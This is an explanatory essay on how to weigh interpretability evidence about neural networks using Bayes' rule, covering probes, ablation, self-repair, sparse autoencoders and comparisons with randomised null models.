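# How to update beliefs about the inside of a neural network from interpretability evidence

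## Degrees of belief about how a neural network computes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines and alters the insides of trained neural networks to try to explain how they produce their outputs. For example, a researcher might propose that one part of a network picks out a repeated name, or that three parts together recall the capital of a country. These explanations are empirical claims and can be wrong. Probability theory offers a standard way to work out how much confidence an explanation deserves and how much a new experiment should change that confidence.

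A neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, combines them using a second set of numbers called weights, passes the results through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this layer after layer to produce an output. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the intermediate numbers, called activations, differ with every input. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, each layer has attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. The activations in the stream at any layer are therefore the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components,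 so researchers can study one contribution at a time.

Nobody designs the computations inside a neural network. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the data, which is why *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built. Because this kind of training scores only the outputs, quite different computations can produce the same behaviour.

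*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw effectively identical pictures of a skull but compute them differently. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, by the usual method, to draw the same skull. A neuron's responses to all the pixels form a picture, so they could compare the insides of the two networks visually. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and a single weight may control a meaningful feature such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, no symmetry appears until the output layer, and changing a single weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

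Language models differ in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a coin to", where the right answer is the name that occurs once. All ten networks get 91 to 99% of these right. In two of them a single head carries the answer, in four it takes two heads, and in three it takes three. In the remaining network no pair of heads is enough, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found has five.

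### What a mechanistic hypothesis claims

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a network do what, and how they produce a behaviour together. What it claims depends first on whether it is about a component, a circuit or an algorithm. For the task with the two names, a claim about a component might be that a particular head copies the name that occurs once. A claim about a circuit is that a particular set of components, with the connections between them, carries out the task. A claim about an algorithm gives the steps (find the names, discard the one that repeats, output the other) and where in the network each step happens.

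Some of these claims assert more than others, and a claim cannot be more probable than any claim it implies. If the network runs an algorithm whose steps are assigned to particular heads, then those heads take part, so the claim about the algorithm cannot be more probable than the claim that they do. Finding the parts is a separate task from explaining what they do, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two as phases of research. The evidence a claim needs also depends on its logical form. One successful set is enough to show that "some set of at most three heads suffices", but showing that "no smaller set suffices" requires ruling out every single head and every pair, of which Pythia-160m has 10,296.

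Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. For a neural network, the implementation is multiplication by weights that anyone with the file can inspect, so the uncertainty is about the goal and the algorithm. They call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Much research on circuits uses a weaker standard, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs.

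Researchers disagree about whether one level of description is the right one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation for interpretability to extract. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They point out that biological mechanisms nest inside one another. The firing of a neuron, for example, is one step in a larger mechanism and has its own mechanism in the opening and closing of ion channels. On their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If mechanisms nest, an account in terms of heads and an account in terms of an algorithm may both be true. In that case they don't compete for credence, and strong evidence for one need not count against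 the other.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take a middle position and treat the choice of level as a hypothesis to test. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds to one kind of input should check whether the wider population still carries the same information without that neuron. A researcher who finds a pattern across the population should check whether a few neurons would be enough to carry it. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes while the attention heads that carried it out changed. In such a case, the claim about the heads holds for only one network, even though many networks share the algorithm.

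Hypotheses about how a network computes differ in scope. A hypothesis may concern one prompt or a whole task, and one network at one moment of training or every network of a certain kind. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a single query from circuits for a capability, which researchers define by a dataset of examples. In a study by He and colleagues, which followed one Pythia run from step 20,000 to the end of training, accuracy on the two-name task stayed between 94 and 100%. Yet the smallest sufficient set of heads they found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints, and the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The number of heads needed does not track model size either. Among three models of one family that recall capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, the one with 1.5 billion parameters needs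 exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three, so a finding about the heads in one of these models is weak evidence about the heads in another.

Loose vocabulary hides such differences. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers use "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different measured quantities, so results described with the same word may not be comparable. He and colleagues avoid this problem by stating their test. A set of heads "carries the answer" if transplanting its activations from another sentence makes the model give that sentence's answer on more than 90% of prompts. A stricter threshold would be a different hypothesis, and the smallest set that met it would be at least as large.

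### How researchers look inside

To probe a network, researchers record its activations on many inputs, label each input with some property, such as the tense of the sentence, and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy means that information about the property can be extracted from the activations. As a check, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and see how accurate it still is.

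Ablation removes a component's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the same component's activation on another input. In both cases researchers measure the effect on the output, for instance how much higher the network still scores the right name than the wrong one.

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect researchers predict in advance from a proposed algorithm. Suppose they propose that three attention heads carry the name the network will output. They run the network on a sentence whose answer is Anna, replace those heads' activations with the ones from a sentence whose answer is Tom, and check whether the network now gives Tom a higher probability than Anna.

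Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network in terms of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph of components and connections, and searches for a small part of the graph that reproduces a behaviour. One automatic procedure, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting each connection whose patch changes the result by less than a chosen threshold. Faster methods estimate the same effects from gradients, but somewhat less accurately.

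Researchers can also read the weights directly. The weight matrices of an attention head determine how it selects earlier positions and what it copies from them. In a small network made up of only two layers of attention heads, a head in the first layer records at each word which word came before it, and a head in the second layer uses these records to continue repeated sequences. For example, after A B C A B, it retrieves C. Larger networks are much harder to read this way, and some researchers now train networks in which most weights are exactly zero, which leaves few connections to trace.

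### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in a claim is 0.8 would risk up to four dollars to win one if the claim is true. Credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1. A credence of exactly 0 or 1 is risky because no later evidence can change it.

The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence e, the posterior P(H | e), read as "the probability of H given e", equals P(H) × P(e | H) / P(e). The term P(e), the overall probability of the evidence, is often hard to work out, but it is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when one divides the formula for one hypothesis by the formula for its rival. What remains is the odds form, which Yudkowsky, So8res and Church, in *Probability notation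 for Bayes' rule*, write as follows:

P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂) = P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e)

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose a researcher trains Pythia-160m an eleventh time and proposes that a single head carries the answer in the two-name task. One head did so in two of the ten earlier runs, which suggests a prior of 0.2. The researcher ablates the strongest head, and accuracy collapses. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a collapse has probability 0.9 if one head carries the answer and 0.3 if it does not. The prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The posterior odds are therefore 3 to 4, which gives a posterior probability of 3/7, or about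 0.43. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the same figures for a patient and a medical test.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such networks, 20 rely on one head, and 18 of those collapse. Of the other 80, 24 collapse. So 18 of the 42 networks that collapse, or about 43%, rely on one head. The predicted result more than doubles the credence in the hypothesis, from 20% to 43%, but the hypothesis is still more likely false than true.

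If accuracy had held up, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or 1 to 7, and the credence would have dropped to about 0.03. The two possible posteriors, weighted by the prior probability of each outcome, average exactly 0.2, the starting credence. The average equals the starting credence for any experiment, so nobody can reasonably expect in advance that a test will raise their credence on average.

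The odds form also separates disagreement about the prior from disagreement about the strength of the evidence. With a prior of 0.5, the same collapse would have led to a posterior of 0.75, and with a prior of 0.02, to about 0.06. Researchers with different priors can still agree that the result multiplied the odds by three, but they must agree on the 0.3, the probability of the collapse if the hypothesis is false. This is usually the difficult part, because the figure has to be an average over every other way the network might work, including ways that nobody has described.

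A result that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged however often it is repeated. He and colleagues built two small systems of noisy units for which this holds exactly. One contains feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but at a fixed delay they turn inputs into outputs in the same way, so no number of input-output trials at that delay favours either. Recording one internal unit as well brings the expected evidence to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four trials. Starting from even odds, evidence of 20 to 1 gives a credence of about 0.95.

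### Why neural networks are unusual objects of inquiry

Few sciences have as much access to what they study as interpretability does. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists its advantages over brain research, starting with the ability to record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as researchers like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point in the network. Controls also take little compute, at least for small models. Researchers can run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or train the same architecture again from another seed.

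To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need to know how often a result turns up when the claimed mechanism is absent. They can often find out by building networks that lack the mechanism and counting how many show the result. Medical researchers have to recruit patients for this kind of test, and cosmologists can't run it at all.

Priors are hard to set because most mechanistic hypotheses have no record like the count of two runs in ten, and even that count comes from only ten networks of one design on one task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has mostly described what mechanisms networks have learned, that explaining how and why these form remains largely an open problem, and that researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. A biologist studying a new enzyme can draw on extensive knowledge of other enzymes.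 Interpretability researchers have some regularities of that kind, such as attention patterns and circuits that recur across models, but Barez and colleagues judge the evidence that networks converge on the same internal representations to be weaker and fragile. Researchers have disagreed even about small networks trained on arithmetic.

A network's computation may also have no description that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption that networks that generalise do have one the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they present it as a conjecture on which interpretability depends. The trained skull network is a small reason to doubt it, though it comes from a toy domain. Whatever credence someone withholds from the conjecture should go to the possibility that no readable explanation of the network is correct.

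So how confident we should be in an account of a network depends on the answers to three questions. The first is how strong a given result is, meaning how much more probable the account makes it than the alternatives do. The second is whether the quality of an explanation (its simplicity or the range of facts it unifies) adds to its probability beyond its fit with the results. The third is how to compare rival accounts, particularly when several of them fit every result equally well.

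## What each kind of interpretability result shows

How strong a result is depends on the claim a researcher wants it to support. One experiment can be good evidence that a network contains a piece of information and poor evidence about how the network computes its answer. Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience, where researchers met this difficulty decades earlier, to separate the inferences that lead from an observation to a mechanism. For the two-name task, the claims would run roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest:

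1. The output of a particular head contains the name that the network is about to give.
2. Later parts of the network use that information.
3. The head's role is to copy the name that occurs once.
4. The head depends on earlier heads that mark the repeated name.
5. Networks trained from other seeds have the same organisation.

Each claim builds on the ones above it, so confidence should decrease down the list. The main alternative to each claim is that only the claims above it are true. To support the claim that a network uses some information, for instance, a result has to be one that would be unlikely if the network contained the information but didn't use it.

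### Information that is present and information that is used

Barez and colleagues give three reasons why a probe can accurately predict a property that the network doesn't use. The probe may rely on a correlate of the property, such as a word's frequency instead of its part of speech. Later layers may ignore the information. Or the probe may be flexible enough to exploit noise in activations that don't contain the information, in which case even the claim that the information is present is false. All three make the probe likely to succeed whether or not the network uses the property, so a successful probe has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the network uses it.

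In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found that a probe could read information from activations that didn't affect a small network's answer, and did poorly on activations that did. They trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in an image with 100% accuracy. The network has separate activations for each patch of the image and for one extra position that gathers information about the whole image. In the final layers, a probe on the patches containing shapes could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe read the count from these patches much less accurately, but replacing their activations did change the answer. For example, when a square's activations in an image with one shape were replaced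 with the same square's activations from an image with two, the network answered "two".

If a probe fails to find information, that is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the network doesn't use it, particularly if the probe looks for an answer the network hasn't finished computing. The experiment covers one model and artificial images, although the pattern held across 20 pairs of those images.

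The link between what a probe can read and what a model uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares how well researchers can recover a concept's parent category from activations with how strongly the same directions control the model's word predictions. Across four models, accuracy at recovering the category ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. The causal influence score was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings, but it was low for Qwen3 14B, even where that model's accuracy was reasonable. Llama 3.1 8B scored relatively well on both measures, so a researcher who based their trust in probes on that model would be overconfident about Qwen3 14B.

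To tell whether a model uses information or merely contains it, researchers have to change the information and measure the downstream effects. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" needs the verb "are", so a model has to keep track of the plural "keys" past the singular "cabinet". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made it worse at choosing the verb. This is evidence that the model used the information, provided that the erasure damaged nothing else.

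Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this test to the parts of a single probe. The probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to each. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would have given fewer than one.

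They then removed equal-sized groups of features. Removing features that ranked highly in both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, at about 12% for features high in both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe. So the probe-only features had some effect on the answer, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

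### Measuring one thing and claiming another

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This association supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

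If changing a layer's activations changes how often a chatbot refuses, a researcher can claim that effect for the prompts tested. To call the layer "the refusal mechanism", the researcher would also have to rule out other ways the network could produce refusals. A counterfactual claim would be that a certain change would have made the chatbot refuse a particular prompt that it complied with.

In the same paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, 53.5% used wording stronger than the method could support. Excluding cases that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the figure to 47%. Language models classified the claims, with only moderate agreement between them. The scheme also treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers use the word more loosely. The percentages therefore show how often a reader could conclude too much, not how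 many findings are false. The likelihood ratio should be based on the method rather than the verb in the abstract. If the only evidence that a model "computes" something is a probe, the reader should update as they would on any other probe result.

### From use to a specific role

Evidence that a component matters doesn't show what it does. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of the features that ranked highly in both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The features might represent whether the statement is true, or they might just make the model more likely to output the word "True". Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't favour either. Asking the model to answer with the letters A and B would help to distinguish them, because removing the features should then change the answers only if they represent truth.

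Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs and derive predictions from it, including which quantities should change and which should stay the same. An interchange intervention tests such a prediction. Many kinds of damage can make a network give a wrong answer, but few would make it give the particular answer that a proposed algorithm predicts.

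An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A researcher has a credence of 0.3 that three heads carry the name the network will output. A probe then reads the name from those heads. This result has probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.7 if it is false, because probes can read names from many places in the network. Next, an interchange intervention on the heads switches the network's answer to the predicted name. That result has probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false.

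| Evidence | If true | If false | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.30 |
| Successful probe | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.37 |
| Successful interchange intervention | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.82 |

The updated odds are 3/7 × 1.36 × 8, or about 4.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two results are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. On the same assumption, about seven successful probes would move the odds as far as the one intervention.

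A failed probe would have moved them further than a successful one. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.30, or 1 to 6, which would have cut the credence from 0.3 to about 0.07. But this depends on the 0.05 chance that the probe fails even though the hypothesis is true. Huang and Chang's middle-layer results suggest that this chance can be much higher. If it were 0.30, neither a failed probe nor a successful one would be evidence about the hypothesis.

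### How ablation misleads in both directions

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant because other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which encourages backups by switching off random units during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual heads and to the full range of text on which the models trained. The amount of compensation, known as self-repair, varies between heads.

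*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives part of the explanation for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It found that when researchers ablate the three heads that copy the right name in the two-name task, two other heads account for 39% of the self-repair. These two heads normally lower the score of the name the model is about to output. Without the copying heads, they have less to suppress, so they lower the score less and the right name keeps part of it.

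Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair works this way. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between and carries no information about which statement it is. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

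contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which opposes the signal until the signal disappears. Lines fitted on three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses to within about 9% of each unit's range, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The other three heads remain unexplained, and the main experiments cover a single task, so other forms of self-repair may exist.

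Calculating the dose also shows that setting a neuron to zero can reverse or strengthen its signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so that 4 is neutral. Setting it to zero on the true statement moves it past both 4 and 3, to a dose of −4, which is a strong signal for "false". On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of +4, which makes the original signal four times as strong. Replacing the activation with its average is neutral on average, but can still give a large dose on pairs whose two activations are close together.

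Self-repair should change the likelihoods in an update. In the example of the eleventh Pythia run, the credence that one head carried the answer fell from 0.2 to 0.03 when accuracy survived the ablation, because that result had a probability of only 0.1 if one head did carry the answer. If self-repair raises that probability to 0.3, the credence falls only to about 0.10.

The opposite error is to mistake general damage for evidence of a specific role. If every task depends on a component, perhaps because it keeps later activations in their usual range, then ablating it will ruin performance on whichever task the researcher is studying. Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience in which briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream,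 so the disruption didn't establish that the region itself produces the song.

Control measurements help distinguish a component with a specific role from a bottleneck, because ablating a component with a specific role should leave unrelated tasks mostly intact. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still always answered "True" or "False" after each ablation, and that ablating random groups of features had little effect. Their most effective ablation removed only about 6% of the size of the activations on average. These results make it unlikely that the answers flipped because the model broke down generally, though the first check doesn't rule out a general bias towards "False".

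In Hu and colleagues' framework, every inference about a mechanism, including one from ablation, depends on how researchers took the measurement. Patching results can vary with the replacement activations and the score used for the output. Probe results also depend on the labels. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point to a network trained on the board game Othello, where labelling by black and white gives very different results from labelling by whose turn it is. The evidence in an update should therefore include the procedure. A result that holds across several reasonable choices of replacement and score is harder to explain as a product of any one of them.

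### Organisation and recurrence

Knowing each component's role isn't enough to know the mechanism, because the roles could depend on one another in several ways. Hu and colleagues tested for such dependence in mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neural activity on both sides of the front of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have maintained the plan by itself, both might have stored copies, or each might have needed the other. When they briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Together, the results suggest that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result would have established alone.

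Combining interventions on a neural network can be informative for the same reason. In the models where two neurons carried the true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues weakened each neuron separately and then both at once. When the weakening was slight, the joint effect on later units was larger than the sum of the separate effects. If the neurons had contributed independently, the joint effect would have equaled that sum. The result fits partial redundancy, in which either neuron still carries some of the signal when the other is weak.

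Experiments on one network would give the same results whether its organisation was universal or peculiar to one training run, so the only way to tell is to repeat them on other seeds and models. As with heads and algorithms, the answer may depend on the level of description. Hu and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds found different individual features, but the larger subspaces those features occupied were reproducible.

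### Behavioural and internal evidence

Researchers can also learn about a network's computations by testing its behavior, as psychologists do with people. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains when such tests are informative. The hypotheses are the strategies the system might be using. The Bayesian calculation has to include each strategy's prior and likelihood, and also auxiliary factors, which affect performance but aren't part of the ability being tested. For a language model, these include the format of the prompt, how the system splits text into tokens, and the training data.

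Since researchers rarely know how these factors are affecting a given test, they have to average over them:

P(e | H) = Σₐ P(e | H, a) × P(a | H)

Here a stands for a possible state of the auxiliary factors, such as a suitable or an unsuitable prompt format. In an invented example, a model with some ability fails a test 10% of the time in a suitable format and 80% in an unsuitable one, while a model without the ability fails 90% of the time in both. If we know the format is suitable, a failure favours the absence of the ability by 9 to 1. If the two formats are equally probable, a model with the ability fails with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45, and the ratio drops to 2 to 1. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows that the model lacks the ability.

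According to the talk, these considerations make internal evidence relatively more valuable for language models than for people. Psychology, neuroscience and evolutionary biology narrow down the strategies people are likely to use, and psychologists understand attention, motivation and the limits of memory well enough to average over them. For language models, researchers have weak priors over strategies and understand the auxiliary factors poorly, so many hypotheses fit the same behaviour.

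The point about priors has good support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. People would add and carry, and researchers understood the network's method only after studying its insides. The ten Pythia runs also support the point, because they had similar accuracy but needed different numbers of heads.

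But internal evidence also depends on factors outside the hypothesis, such as the strength of an ablation, the labels of a probe and the amount of self-repair. Researchers have to average over these too. An intervention whose strength varies from prompt to prompt may distinguish between hypotheses no better than a behavioural test whose format is uncertain.

Behavioural tests of language models can also be stronger than tests of people, because researchers can choose everything a model learns from, which no one could do for a child learning language. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs stand next to each other. These models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, which is hard to explain if they had only learned to match neighbouring words. Williams and colleagues argue that unusual errors and patterns of breakdown can be signatures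 of particular algorithms. They also call a sharp division between behavioural and mechanistic methods misleading, and most interventions do measure their effects in the network's outputs.

For some hypotheses, behaviour is the better evidence. Friedman and Duede ask whether a language model believes a statement or merely accepts it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe that separates true from false statements could succeed in either case, so they propose varying the evidence and the stakes and observing what the model does. However, their example concerns the kind of mental state a model has, while the talk's claim is about algorithms.

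Internal evidence plausibly distinguishes between rival algorithms better than behavioural evidence does, provided that the algorithms predict different results from a well-controlled intervention and that behaviour leaves them about equally probable. This advantage would shrink if researchers came to understand prompt formats and other auxiliary factors as well as psychologists understand attention. It is also of little use where nobody has done the experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mechanistic evidence about the cognition of bare language models is strongest for their internal models of the world, and only in limited domains such as board games. Such evidence is mostly absent for language models that act as agents, so confidence in accounts of how they reason rests almost entirely on behaviour.

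## False alarms and missed mechanisms

A method's false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a mechanism when the mechanism is absent, and its power is the probability that it reports the mechanism when it is present. The likelihood ratio is power / false-alarm rate when the method reports a mechanism, and (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate) when it finds nothing.

A low false-alarm rate usually matters more than high power. In the eleventh Pythia run example, the power was 0.9 and the false-alarm rate was 0.3, a ratio of 3. Raising the power to 1 would have increased the ratio only to 3.3, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.03 would have increased it to 30. The 0.3 was invented, but researchers can measure the real rate by counting false alarms on a null model, a system they know lacks the claimed mechanism.

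### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. It tested many small volumes separately and didn't correct for the number of tests. If 1,000 tests each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 50 will give a positive result even when there is nothing to find.

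*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the mistake on purpose with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and found the principal components at each layer, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

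The correlations are the easier problem to fix. A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 tests would need a p-value below 0.0005. The researchers don't expect their correlations to remain significant at that threshold. The probe's success probably isn't due to chance, because reviews contain words like "awful" and "wonderful", and even random layers turn different words into different activations, which a probe can learn to tell apart. The probe can therefore read sentiment from the activations even though BERT didn't learn to encode it.

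### Comparing a network with random copies

A better test for probes compares the trained network with randomised copies of itself instead of with guessing. Suppose a researcher trains the same probe on a network and on 20 copies with random weights. If training made no difference to the probe, the real network would be just one more random draw, and each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to have the highest accuracy. The real network would therefore come first by luck once in 21 times, a probability of about 0.048. With B copies, the p-value is:

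p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.0099 with B = 100 copies. The added 1 counts the real network itself. Without it, a network that beat all 20 copies in a smaller test would have a p-value of zero, which 20 comparisons can't justify.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies in each. The sentiment task used 1,000 sentences. Probes on the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in later layers. BERT may still have learned a good deal about sentiment, but the probes' accuracy is only weak evidence that it did, because the accuracy would have been similar if it hadn't.

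For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers do better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because the random copies also preserve the identity of a word, from which its part of speech can often be guessed.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. So the network learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain, but the probe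 would have had most of its success even with random layers.

The number of random copies also limits how strong the evidence can be. If training made no difference, the trained network has a 1/21 chance of outscoring all 20 copies. If training did make a difference, that chance is at most 1, so the result alone can multiply the odds that training mattered by at most 21. With 100 copies, the limit is 101. A researcher who wants to claim stronger evidence has to use the size of the gap in scores, which requires assuming something about how the random copies' scores are distributed.

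### Interpretable features in random networks

By 2018, researchers had randomised a classifier's weights and found that its saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to the classifier, could still look plausible. Others found that probes could read information from randomised embeddings. More recent studies have also checked sparse autoencoders against random networks.

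In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other text activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. To check that the scores could be low at all, the researchers also fed the trained model random noise in place of its word embeddings, and the scores fell almost to chance.

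The features did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. In the randomised networks, features tended to respond to one word or a few, even in later layers, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of words as the layers went on. A description like "the word 'bank'" is easy to confirm and can be correct for a feature in a random network. So a high score is decent evidence that a feature responds to certain text, but poor evidence that the network learned to compute anything.

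The false-alarm rate also depends on the network and the data. Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap between trained and random networks in their smaller models, and they cite earlier work in which the same kind of score distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. They also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

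Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of a sparse autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. This version's features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for those of an ordinary autoencoder. They also worked about as well for editing a fact, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing other facts.

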